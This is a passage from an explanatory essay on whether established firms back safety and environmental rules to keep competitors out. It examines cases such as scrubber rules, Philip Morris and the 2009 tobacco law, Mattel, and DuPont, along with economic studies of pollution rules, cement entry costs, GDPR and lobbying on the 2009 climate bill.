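MIT OpenCourseWare's *Clean Coal/ Dirty Air/ Trading Filth (A)* (2011) dates the federal government's first major role in controlling air pollution to a 1970 law. The limit that followed allowed a new coal-fired power plant to emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in its fuel. The plant's owner could install a scrubber, which washes sulfur dioxide out of the smoke, or burn low-sulfur coal from the western states. The second option threatened eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulfur.

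Eastern coal producers and the miners' union wanted every new plant to remove a percentage of its sulfur dioxide, however clean its coal. Environmental groups wanted the same rule, and Congress wrote it into the Clean Air Act in 1977. If a utility had to buy a scrubber anyway, it had much less reason to pay to haul coal from Wyoming. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler called the result a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers" in the subtitle of *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Yandle counted western miners and electricity customers among the losers.

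This case differs from the others because the coal producers did not have to comply with the rule themselves. Utilities bought the scrubbers and passed the cost to their customers. The rule made rivals' coal more expensive to use without adding to eastern mines' own costs, so those mines did not face the trade-off that makes many incumbents hesitate.

Environmentalists also wanted scrubbers, because a plant that burns low-sulfur coal and scrubs the smoke emits less than one that only burns low-sulfur coal, and they hoped to keep the West's air clean. *EPA bends to industry pressure on coal NSPS* describes a bitter dispute after 1977 that set environmentalists against the coal industry and the utilities over how much pollution new plants must remove. A scrubber requirement helped high-sulfur coal, but a very low ceiling on emissions could have kept it out of new plants even with scrubbers.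 When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a standard in 1979, environmentalists sued because they thought it too lax, and utilities sued because they thought it too strict.

The law had exempted existing plants. Issues in Science and Technology's *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal* explains that Congress had expected owners to add controls when they expanded or modernized, but old coal plants kept producing a large share of the country's air pollution. Ackerman and Hassler warned that eastern air could even get dirtier as utilities put off replacing old plants. In 1990 Congress dropped the percentage requirement and introduced tradable emission permits, which let utilities choose the cheapest way to cut sulfur. Many switched to western coal, which by then was much cheaper to ship by rail. By the end of the decade, mines west of the Mississippi were producing more coal than those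 east of it.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes, and Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued to stop it. They won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, then began asking Congress to give the FDA much of the authority that the company had sued to block.

The cigarette case is the best documented of the four because Philip Morris had to release its internal documents after a legal settlement with the states. McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, studied about 3,000 of them, mostly from 2000 and 2001. The company publicly called for "tough" but "reasonable" regulation while its lawyers drafted model bills. It also tried to hide its support for two bills it preferred. One of its lawyers told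 a congressman that other tobacco companies' opposition was useful because it kept the effort from looking like a favor to the industry.

Philip Morris supported the law that Congress passed in 2009, even though it was much stricter than the company's 2001 proposals.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What Congress enacted in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA can reduce it, but not to zero |
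| Warnings | Text only | Large pictures on the front and back of the pack |
| "Light" and similar terms | Permitted | Forbidden unless the FDA approves a reduced-risk claim |
| Test for reduced-risk products | Benefit to the individual smoker | Effect on the whole population |
| State powers | Keep existing federal limits | States can regulate marketing but not the product itself |

Philip Morris's competitors fought the law. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds, which made Camel, called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades", according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. Others called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) explains that Philip Morris had about half of the American cigarette market, and smaller companies feared that tight limits on marketing would stop them from winning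 its customers. The law also made entry harder. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) points out that any product on sale by February 15, 2007 could stay on the market without FDA approval. Later products generally needed approval unless they were substantially equivalent to an older one. Glantz and his coauthors, who thought the law too weak, argued that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris by preserving the status quo.

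Yet the established rivals did not obviously suffer. Marlboro held more than 38% of the market throughout 2002 to 2013. *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands* (Miller Lo, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports that its share averaged 39% from 2014 to 2019, while the share of a competing brand, Newport, grew by 17.6%. Another competitor, Pall Mall, rose from 1.7% in 2002 to 8.9% in 2013, probably helped by a federal tax increase that sent smokers looking for cheaper brands. The law's critics predicted that Marlboro's share would hold steady, but it had been just as steady before the law. There was also little competition left to suppress, since three companies already held more than 90% of the market by 2004, according to *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?*.

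McDaniel and Malone concluded that Philip Morris sought regulation mainly to repair its reputation. In a poll the company commissioned in 2001, telling people that it supported FDA regulation cut the proportion with an unfavorable view of it from 50% to 35%. A better reputation might help with juries, legislators and the share price. The company also thought regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. McDaniel and Malone do not describe hurting competitors as a motive. But the documents they studied largely predate the company's acceptance of the stricter terms, so they cannot explain why it conceded so much.

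The approval requirement mattered most for e-cigarettes, which barely existed when Congress chose the 2007 cutoff. When the FDA extended its rules to them in 2016, almost every e-cigarette on sale had come out too late for the exemption, so they needed permission while ordinary cigarettes could stay on the shelves. The first e-cigarette to receive permission, in 2021, belonged to R.J. Reynolds, which had fought the law. Smaller companies can get permission too. The FDA (2026) authorized four products made by one of them, Glas, in May.

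Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, now sells e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, and it has turned against how the FDA runs its approval system. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that Altria and Reynolds subsidiaries are trying to overturn the agency's approval rule. They complain that reviews run years past the legal deadline while illegal Chinese products flood the market. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules for approving nicotine* (2026) also describes a huge backlog and routine violations of that deadline. The FDA announced in September 2026 that it would consider changes.

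### Mattel and the toy-testing law

Mattel, the world's largest toymaker at the time, recalled around 20 million toys in 2007, some for lead paint and many more for small magnets that children could swallow. Its trade association then endorsed mandatory safety testing. In July 2008 Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which lowered the limits on lead and required manufacturers to have children's products tested by independent laboratories. A manufacturer's own laboratory could qualify if it had safeguards against pressure from management. Mattel applied, and in 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission approved several Mattel laboratories.

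Small toymakers had to pay outside laboratories to test their toys, and some reported quotes of up to $4,000 for a single type of toy. At that price, a woodworker who makes 200 toy trucks would pay $20 a truck. Makers of handmade toys organized to change the law, and the German toy company Selecta stopped selling in the United States. Critics found it galling that the company whose recalls had helped bring about the law could test its own toys.

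It is hard to credit Mattel with getting the law passed, though. After a year of alarming recalls, the House approved it by 424 votes to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3. Mattel had a strong interest in persuading parents that toys were safe again, and it already had laboratories because a company of its size tests toys constantly. It also paid a $2.3 million penalty in 2009 over its lead-painted toys. The laboratory provision is better evidence of Mattel's influence than the law as a whole. Other manufacturers could also apply under it, but few small ones had a laboratory.

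The commission postponed much of the required testing soon after the law passed. In 2011 Congress let small firms skip outside testing under some of the rules, though not for hazards such as lead paint. The exemption applied to firms with no more than $1 million in yearly sales of consumer products, and only to items they made in quantities of no more than 7,500 a year. The limit on lead in children's products became stricter the same month.

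### Factory hours and the ozone layer

Economists have found the same motive much earlier, in Britain's Factory Act of 1833, which restricted children's working hours in textile mills. In 1977 Howard Marvel argued that the act favored large steam-powered mills. Water-powered mills had to stop when the river was low and made up the time later with long days, which the act limited. If water-powered mills produced less, cloth prices would rise and the owners of steam mills would gain.

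This account explains why some mill owners might have welcomed the law, but it leaves out much of the politics. Campaigners for factory children wanted a stricter bill that would also have given older workers a ten-hour day. Mill owners got Parliament to appoint a commission of inquiry first, which led to the 1833 law. They may have supported it to avoid something worse, as the Chicago packers did with the House bill in 1906. Parliament later tightened the limits anyway and adopted a ten-hour day for women and young people in 1847.

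The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. After resisting regulation for years, it publicly supported international limits in 1986. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFC use. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the evidence didn't justify stopping production, but later that month the company announced that it would phase CFCs out.

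Scholars disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company saw a chance to replace a cheap, mature product with more profitable substitutes, which customers would buy only if regulation forced them to. The timing is also consistent with a response to new science, because a major report on ozone loss came out between the chief executive's letter and the phase-out decision. DuPont also had reason to fear that the United States would act alone and leave foreign competitors free to sell CFCs, whereas an international limit would bind them too. DuPont doesn't seem to have been the only producer of substitutes, since the British company ICI began making the main one at about the same time. Governments moved from halving CFC use to ending it, and later restricted the substitutes too.

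### Carmakers against the airbag

Carmakers, by contrast, resisted airbag rules. Federal regulators first proposed requiring automatic crash protection in 1969. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, visited President Nixon at the White House to complain about safety rules, and the administration put off the requirement. Regulators issued a new version in 1977, which the Reagan administration revoked in 1981. Insurers challenged that decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the government, remarking that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

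General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, so it had more experience with them than its competitors. It could have pressed for a requirement that others would struggle to meet, but it opposed one along with other carmakers. Under a 1984 compromise, the requirement would lapse if states covering two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws, so carmakers lobbied the states for those laws. Insurers, who paid for injuries, were the companies with a commercial reason to want airbags. Carmakers softened their opposition only when buyers began to value airbags. By 1990 Iacocca, now at Chrysler, was advertising them, and Congress later required them in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

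### How the choice of cases misleads

Most of these cases are well known because someone was looking for examples of firms that profited from regulation. Kolko wanted to overturn a flattering history of reform, and Yandle chose the scrubber rule to illustrate his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory. Choosing cases this way is a reasonable way to show that firms can profit from regulation, but it doesn't show how often they do.

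Case histories don't show how often large firms support safety rules in order to hurt smaller competitors. Suppose a country adopts 1,000 costly safety rules, and large firms support ten of them for that reason. A historian could fill a book with those ten. If large firms had supported 400 for that reason, the book would still have room for only about ten and would look much the same. Someone else could write an equally convincing book about industries that fought safety rules, using airbags, asbestos and leaded gasoline as examples. Philip Morris could appear in that book if the author began in 1996, or in the first one if the author began in 2001.

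Selection can also distort the story within a single case. A writer who already knows that small packers declined after 1906 will read Wilson's testimony as part of a plan, although he would have had the same reason to give it if no small packers had closed. The Marlboro figures help correct this, since nobody could have guessed them from the angry quotations in the press. Case histories seldom cover laws that hurt small firms while large firms stayed silent, or laws that large firms backed without gaining anything.

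To estimate how common the pattern is, a researcher would have to choose the rules before finding out who supported them. The sample would have to include rules that failed, since an incumbent may ask for a barrier and not get it. It would also need similar industries without a new rule, because small meatpackers, toymakers and cigarette companies can lose market share for many other reasons.

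## Statistical studies of whether rules keep competitors out

Economists have also measured what happened to entry, plant sizes and market shares after particular rules took effect. Most compare heavily regulated industries with lightly regulated ones, or one industry before and after a law. They usually choose a law because it affected many firms, regardless of who supported it, so their results should be less skewed than a collection of famous cases. But other conditions usually change around the same time, and some studies are much better than others at separating a law's effect from that of recessions, energy prices or new technology.

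### Small plants under the pollution laws of the 1970s

The United States passed major air and water pollution laws in 1970 and 1972. In *The Effect of Environmental Regulation on Optimal Plant Size and Factor Shares*, Pashigian (1984) asked whether these laws had hurt small factories more than large ones. His shorter account, *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, ranks industries by what they spent on pollution control as a share of value added, which is sales minus the cost of purchased materials. The top twenty, including copper, oil refining and pulp mills, spent 4.7% on average, while the bottom twenty, including jewelry and book publishing, spent less than 0.1%.

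Between 1972 and 1977, the top twenty industries lost 5.9% of their plants, although their output grew faster than manufacturing output overall. Small plants' share of these industries rose from 25% in 1958 to 30% in 1972, then fell back to 25% by 1977. Small plants gained share between 1972 and 1977 in the industries with little pollution to control.

The 1970s also brought an energy crisis and a new federal workplace safety agency. To separate their effects from those of environmental rules, Pashigian ran a regression on 220 industries, a calculation that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He concluded that without environmental rules, small plants would have held about 32% of the high-pollution industries in 1977, seven percentage points more than they did. He could not tell whether the surviving plants earned more as a result.

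### Gains in wages and profits

Bartel and Thomas (1987), in *Predation through Regulation*, looked for gains to some manufacturers from the rules of the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 1974 and 1978. They argued that a rule can favor a firm that complies more cheaply than others or that inspectors treat more leniently. For example, unionized plants tended to be safer already, so a safety rule mostly raised costs for their non-union competitors. Pollution law set tighter limits for new plants and for plants in regions with clean air, which put factories in the South and West at a disadvantage to older ones in the Northeast and Midwest.

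Bartel and Thomas measured each industry's burden by its OSHA fines and its spending on pollution control. They checked whether regulated industries did better when they had larger plants, more union members or more northern workers. In the 1985 working-paper version, they estimated that the rules raised wages by 5.4% more in the most northern industry than in one with no northern workers. The rules raised the return on assets by 12.8% more in the most unionized industry than in one without unions.

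The evidence that large plants profited is much weaker. An industry with average unionization and an average location lost profits from the rules regardless of plant size, and any advantage of size ended at about 205 workers per plant. Bartel and Thomas trusted the wage results more, because their profit data were poor and workers may have captured most of the gain. They also had only industry averages, so they had to infer transfers between firms rather than observe them. They acknowledged that their case for "predation" was incomplete because they had not shown that the rules did consumers more harm than good.

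### Do small firms pay more to comply?

An annual audit that costs every firm the same burdens the smallest firms most, and both studies suggested that pollution and safety rules have a similar effect. Data on actual spending mostly suggest the opposite. Evans (1986), in *The Differential Effect of Regulation across Plan Size*, criticized Pashigian for relying on industry-level data and compared pollution spending per employee at plants of different sizes. Larger plants spent more in 375 of 403 industries, and the difference was statistically significant in 214 of those 375.

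Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, used 321,526 annual plant records from 1974 to 2005. After allowing for industry, state and year, they found that plants with at least 1,000 workers spent between $1.91 and $5.49 more on pollution control per $1,000 of output than plants with fewer than 50. The range is wide because half of the smallest plants reported spending nothing. The estimate is $1.91 if all these reports were true and $5.49 if none were. A 2010 study had put the environmental cost per employee almost five times higher at small businesses than at large ones, but Becker and colleagues did not find this. They concluded that exemptions and lighter enforcement for small plants outweighed any economies of scale in compliance.

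In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated what firms spend on complying with government rules of every kind, not just pollution rules. They combined federal survey data on the occupations at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of each occupation's tasks, then added up the wages paid for compliance work. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on this work. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell.

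The burden was therefore heaviest for mid-sized firms. A firm with 500 employees has presumably outgrown many of the exemptions for small businesses, but it cannot spread the cost of a compliance department over as many workers as a much larger firm can. AI developers somewhat behind the leaders may be in the same position. Trebbi and his coauthors' main measure covers employees' wages, so it understates what small firms pay if they hire outside lawyers and accountants instead.

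Two things might explain why small plants lost ground in Pashigian's industries even if they spent less on pollution control. First, plants drop out of the spending data when they close, so the data may leave out the small plants that found the rules hardest to bear. Second, the data cover only existing plants, while the toughest requirements may apply to new ones. Becker and colleagues make this second point and also cite a study of 170 industries, published in 2000, which found that fewer small businesses formed where pollution control was expensive.

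### The price of entering the cement industry

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, estimated the cost of entry directly, using data on American cement makers before and after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Cement is so heavy for its price that producers sell most of it within 200 miles, which divides the country into 27 regional markets. Each typically has about four producers, so one new plant makes a noticeable difference.

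The amendments required existing plants to get operating permits. New plants also needed an additional certification, including engineering reports on their effects on local air and water. Regulators did not finalize the new emission limits for another twelve years, so making a ton of cement cost no more than before. This delay let Ryan isolate the sunk cost of entry, the money a company must spend to enter a market and cannot recover by leaving.

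Cement companies opened fifteen plants in the 1980s and only four from 1990 to 1998. Ryan could not infer the cost of entry from these counts, because companies might have stayed away for lack of profit. He therefore first estimated how much each company would produce, and how likely it was to expand, close or enter, depending on its own capacity and its competitors'. He estimated entry and exit separately for the years before and after 1990.

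He then estimated the costs that would explain this behavior. He assumed that each company did whatever was most profitable given what the others were doing, and calculated what a new plant would earn over its lifetime in different kinds of markets. If companies seldom build where a plant would be worth $50 million after paying for its equipment, entry must usually cost more than $50 million. How often they do build indicates how widely the cost varies. Ryan estimated that a potential entrant facing such a market would have built in about one year in ten before 1990 and one year in twenty-six afterward.

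The average cost of entry rose by 22%, from $183 million to $223 million. Few companies would pay that much, and most of those that entered had unusually low costs. The cost of adding capacity did not change by a statistically significant amount, as one would expect from a law that had so far mainly affected new plants.

Finally, Ryan simulated 200 years of a market modeled on Alabama's, once with the old entry costs and once with the new ones. He did this for a market that already had two producers and for one that had none.

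| Effect of the higher entry cost | Market with two incumbents | Market with no producers yet |
|---|---|---|
| Years out of 200 with four producers | 50 fewer | 47 fewer |
| Average price per ton | $1.44 higher | $1.47 higher |
| Profit of the largest incumbent, or of one entrant | $33 million higher | $12 million lower |
| Loss to cement buyers | $63 million | $66 million |
| Total loss, leaving out cleaner air | $30 million | $120 million |

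The same rule therefore helped a company already in the market and hurt one that still had to enter. An entrant pays more to enter but faces fewer competitors. Other companies see the same opportunity and also enter at the higher cost, which uses up the gain. The largest incumbent gains overall if its own permit costs less than $33 million, and industry sources estimate that a permit costs $5 million to $10 million. A regulator who looked only at the cost of the permit would have concluded that the rule hurt that company.

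Ryan's estimate of a $33 million gain has a standard error of $19 million, so the true figure could be close to zero. His estimated rise in entry costs is also several times the $5 million to $10 million that industry sources expected the new certification to cost. Those sources may have overlooked the cost of delay, or something else may have discouraged companies from building after 1990, which Ryan's method would count as part of the cost of entry. He had no unregulated cement industry for comparison. In his favor, American cement use grew by 28% from 1990 to 1998, which should have attracted more new plants, and importers supplied much of the increase.

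Ryan's lower estimate for the whole country is about $810 million, which is the $30 million loss multiplied by 27 markets. He gives little weight to his upper estimate of $3.2 billion, which assumes that the industry had to start again from nothing.

### Data protection and the largest web companies

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how firms collect and share personal data, on May 25, 2018. The regulation affected vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services, because they usually receive data about a site's visitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 popular websites through that year. The study's software visited each site repeatedly, posing as a French user, and recorded which vendors the site contacted.

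A week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, and sites mostly kept the big ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. The index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%.

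A website is exposed to legal risk through the vendors it shares data with, so it has reason to use fewer of them and to choose those it expects to offer the best product or the most reliable compliance. A small vendor can therefore lose business even if it follows the law perfectly and its compliance costs are no higher than a large vendor's. Concentration rose by similar amounts at sites with and without software for privacy notices and consent requests, which suggests that websites' decisions caused the increase, not visitors refusing consent.

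By the end of 2018 overall concentration had returned to its original level, though in advertising it was still 6.3% higher. Website owners may have become less cautious when no penalties came, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The later figures are also harder to interpret because the use of vendors had been growing for years. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group either, since the law also covers foreign websites that target Europeans. They rely most on the first week, when it is hard to see what else could have caused such a sudden drop.

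The GDPR seems to have had a much larger effect on mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run.

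According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, so the loss was not limited to apps that few people would have used. The remaining apps were less intrusive, as the law intended. These figures count apps, not companies, so they do not show how much of the loss fell on small developers.

### Regulation and the decline of American startups

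In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok tested whether the growth of federal regulation explains why Americans start fewer businesses than they used to, and concluded that it does not. New firms fell from about 12% of all American firms in the late 1980s to about 8% after the recession of 2008. Regulation might explain this decline if rules generally kept newcomers out.

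Goldschlag and Tabarrok used a database called RegData, which counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the Code of Federal Regulations and estimates which industries each passage applies to. They matched the counts to census figures on new firms and on the jobs that firms create and destroy. If regulation had caused the decline in startups, the decline should have been largest in the industries with the most restrictions, or in those where restrictions were growing fastest. They found no such pattern. Startups had declined across the economy, including in lightly regulated industries. Tabarrok has long criticized the FDA for being too strict about new drugs, so he probably wasn't hoping for this result.

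The result is strong evidence that regulation in general has not held back new business, but it is less informative about any single rule. A word count gives a labeling requirement the same weight as a ban, and RegData's federal counts leave out state licenses and local zoning. Some rules also help newcomers, such as one requiring a telephone company to connect its competitors' calls. If an industry had one rule that shut out entrants and another that let them in, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

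James Bailey and Diana Thomas drew a different conclusion from the same database in *Regulating Away Competition* (2017). They reported that a 10% increase in an industry's restrictions was associated with about half a percent fewer new firms, and that large firms were less likely than small ones to leave heavily regulated industries. Even if they are right, the effect on new firms is so small that only an enormous increase in regulation could explain the fall in startups.

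Overlap between rules may matter more than their number. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova found in *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025) that when several federal agencies oversee the same issue, fewer firms enter the industry and small firms are more likely to leave. They attributed this partly to duplicated work, but more to inconsistent demands from the agencies.

### Motives and benefits

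These studies measure what happened to firms after a rule was introduced, so they don't establish that incumbents asked for it to keep competitors out. A firm can profit from a law it ignored or fought. According to Ryan, the cement industry's trade association went to court over the emission requirements of the 1990 amendments, even though established producers were probably gaining from the certification of new plants. American technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR before it passed, but Google and Facebook gained market share when it took effect. French regulators later fined both over their use of cookies.

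Firms that never sought a rule may still defend it once they benefit. Pashigian was surprised that nobody had made a serious effort to relieve small plants, since Congress and the EPA usually responded quickly when small businesses complained. He expected the owners of large plants and environmental groups to fight any such relief. He left open whether any of those owners had foreseen their advantage from the beginning. To find out, a researcher would need evidence of what the firms expected and asked for, which plant counts and market shares don't provide.

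A rule that keeps competitors out may still be worth having. Ryan's $810 million estimate covers higher prices and lost sales over all future years, but he deliberately left out the value of cleaner air. At $10 million per death prevented, the rule would offset this loss by preventing about 81 deaths nationwide over the same period. It might well do so, but most of the loss comes from certifying new plants, and Ryan did not estimate how much pollution certification prevented. Lower cement production alone would have reduced pollution somewhat.

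Janßen and colleagues' estimate of what users lost when apps disappeared under the GDPR has the same problem, because it puts no value on privacy. If an app was popular because it was free, and free because its developer sold users' locations, its disappearance was at least partly what legislators intended. A useful app whose developer couldn't afford a lawyer is a real loss, but a count of missing apps doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

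A rule whose benefits exceed its costs may still exclude more competitors than necessary. Suppose a certification costs each new plant $40 million and prevents $2 billion of harm. The rule is worth keeping, but if a simpler procedure would prevent the same harm for $5 million a plant, the other $35 million only protects incumbents.

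## Studies of what firms ask regulators for

To find out what companies want from regulators, political scientists have studied petitions, lobbying records and public statements, mostly on pesticides and climate policy.

### Pesticide makers against their own products

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta considered too dangerous to the environment. Syngenta had once held the patent on that pesticide and been its only seller. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, argues that companies routinely seek bans on products they once held patents on. When a patent expires, other companies can sell cheap copies, and the inventor earns much less from the product. A ban removes the copies, which reduces competition for the inventor's newer, patented alternative, and the inventor loses little because it has already shifted to the newer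 product.

Perlman examined American limits on pesticide residue on food and found that they routinely became stricter for older, less lucrative products. If regulators had responded only to danger, a pesticide's commercial value should not have mattered after accounting for its toxicity. Lab Manager's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* reports that the sample ran from 1996 to 2015 and that the main safety characteristics did not fully explain the changes. Perlman also found public petitions in which companies asked for stricter standards on their own less profitable products.

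The companies got these results by supplying information, so the regulator need not have been corrupt or even friendly. A manufacturer usually knows more than anyone else about its product's risks. If it gives the regulator accurate evidence of harm, the regulator is doing its job by acting on it, and the public may be safer. But a company with this motive has reason to withhold such evidence while its patent lasts. Princeton SPIA (2019) quotes Perlman as saying that scholars have concentrated on how companies capture complicit regulators and need to learn more about how companies use information.

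### Rivals' costs and the climate bill of 2009

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and make companies hold tradable permits for what they emitted. The Senate never passed it. The aluminum producer Alcoa was one of the bill's most vocal supporters, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if it became law. Smelting aluminum takes a lot of electricity. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that covered nearly 70% of its smelting, while Noranda's only smelter bought its power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal.

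Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, modeled how large such a difference must be for a firm to gain from a costly law. In the earlier market, two identical firms each earn $400 before fixed costs. If a climate law adds $10 to the dirtier firm's cost per unit and $4 to the cleaner firm's, the cleaner firm's profit rises to $427. If the law instead adds $6 to the cleaner firm's cost, that firm's profit falls to $374. With two firms, the cleaner one gains only if its cost rises by less than half as much as the other's.

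Support is easier to explain when a firm has more domestic competitors. With four domestic firms, one of them gains if its added cost is less than three-quarters of the others' average. Foreign competitors that the law doesn't bind make support harder to explain. If two of the four firms are abroad, a domestic firm gains only if its added cost is less than a quarter of its one domestic rival's.

To test the idea, Kennard used location as a stand-in for cost, since companies in coal-burning areas could expect their electricity prices to rise. For each company listed on an American stock exchange, Kennard calculated what share of its competitors were in zip codes that relied heavily on coal power. A second measure used zip codes with coal reserves instead. Kennard counted a company as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. The regressions controlled for the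 company's own location, market share and other characteristics, and covered 531 companies with the first measure and about 2,700 with the second.

Companies were more likely to support the bill when their competitors faced higher costs. When competitors' exposure was one standard deviation above average, the probability of support was about 70% higher than usual. The usual probability was low because most listed companies did not lobby on the bill. Kennard describes the estimates as purely correlational.

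A company's own exposure to coal had no statistically significant effect. Kennard takes this as a sign that companies care more about relative costs than absolute ones. But in the model a company's own costs matter too, because whatever its rivals pay, it gains more when it pays less itself. The result may instead reflect that location is a poor measure of what a particular company would have paid.

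The model also implies that softening a rule for the firms it hurts most narrows the cost difference that made other firms support the rule. In some cases the government then ends up with a weaker rule, even though the average cost of complying has fallen.

### Opposing, supporting and hedging

Firms also support rules they expect to lose from. In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) studied how companies responded to the European Union's plans for emissions trading. Meckling sorted their strategies by whether a rule would help or hurt the firm and by how much pressure for regulation the firm perceived.

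| Effect of the rule on the firm | Little pressure for regulation | Strong pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| It would hurt | Oppose | Hedge |
| It would help | Stay out | Support |

A firm hedges when it backs a mild rule to avoid a harsher one, as the Chicago packers did in 1906. A firm stays out when a rule would benefit it but is unlikely to pass, because it would spend money and lose goodwill on a campaign that would probably fail.

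In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) used a similar scheme to follow American electric utilities, oil companies and carmakers from the mid-1990s to 2020. They call support "strategic" when the rule conflicts with the firm's financial interests and "sincere" when it serves them. This use of "sincere" is unusual because it includes a company that backs a rule only to harm a competitor.

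Research traces firms' strategic support for regulation to political changes: a credible threat of costlier regulation, activist campaigns, or other companies joining the supporters. American Electric Power generated 84% of its electricity from coal and Duke Energy nearly 70%, yet both backed emissions trading in the late 2000s. By then many executives thought a federal limit on emissions was almost inevitable, and the EPA was preparing to regulate greenhouse gases itself if Congress did not. Duke's chief executive, Jim Rogers, said that when a parade forms in Washington, you can let it walk over you or "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours".

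The support of these heavy emitters depended on generous free permits. Some of the oil companies that joined them also stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association working against the legislation. American Electric Power opposed the Clean Power Plan of 2014, the next major federal attempt to limit power plants' emissions.

Sincere support, in Vormedal and Meckling's sense, tends to follow changes in policy or markets. Kennard describes a case that followed a policy change. Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004, then discovered that it burdened competitors' older gas plants far more than its own. In 2007 Xcel joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement. Firms may also defend a law because they have spent money complying with it, as American insurers and hospitals did when opponents of the 2010 health insurance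 law took it to the Supreme Court. Others want foreign competitors to face the rules they already face at home. German carmakers, for example, lobbied for Europe-wide emission limits in the 1980s after Germany began to require catalytic converters.

Market changes shifted firms' positions more slowly. As gas became cheaper, the utility Dominion cut coal from 47.5% of its generation in 2006 to 15% in 2017, and it went to court to defend the Clean Power Plan. The type of owner may affect whether a company can wait for such gains. Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, found that American firms with more short-term investors opposed climate policy more.

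Vormedal and Meckling check whether a company's support for stricter rules is sincere by comparing its position with its likely profits and seeing whether the position changes when the political setting does. General Motors, for example, sided with the Trump administration's effort to loosen fuel-economy standards, then returned to supporting the stricter ones shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election.

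Under Vormedal and Meckling's comparison with profits, a company's support for a rule that would cost it money counts as strategic, even if its executives support the rule because they think it is necessary. They acknowledge that inferring what firms really want is a problem for their study, as for others of its kind. In *Breaking ranks*, Drahos (2025), who interviewed people at American oil and gas companies about limits on methane, allows for a wider range of motives. A company may truly want a rule that costs it money, because the worst polluters damage the whole industry's reputation and the rule would restrain them.

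A firm can also have several motives at once. In 2018 ExxonMobil gave $1 million to a campaign for a carbon tax starting at $40 a ton. The tax would have added only about 35 cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline, but it would have driven coal out of power generation, which would have helped gas producers such as Exxon. Exxon also faced lawsuits and activist campaigns over its record on climate change. Vormedal and Meckling judged its support partly sincere and partly strategic. They expect gas producers to oppose a rising carbon tax once coal is gone, because gas will then be the dirtiest fuel left.

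### How often firms support costly rules

*The Enemy of My Enemy* reports in its appendix that at least about 35% of the firms that lobbied on the 2009 climate bill supported it, and that about a third of these supporters were electric utilities. That much support is surprising for a bill that would have raised energy costs across the economy.

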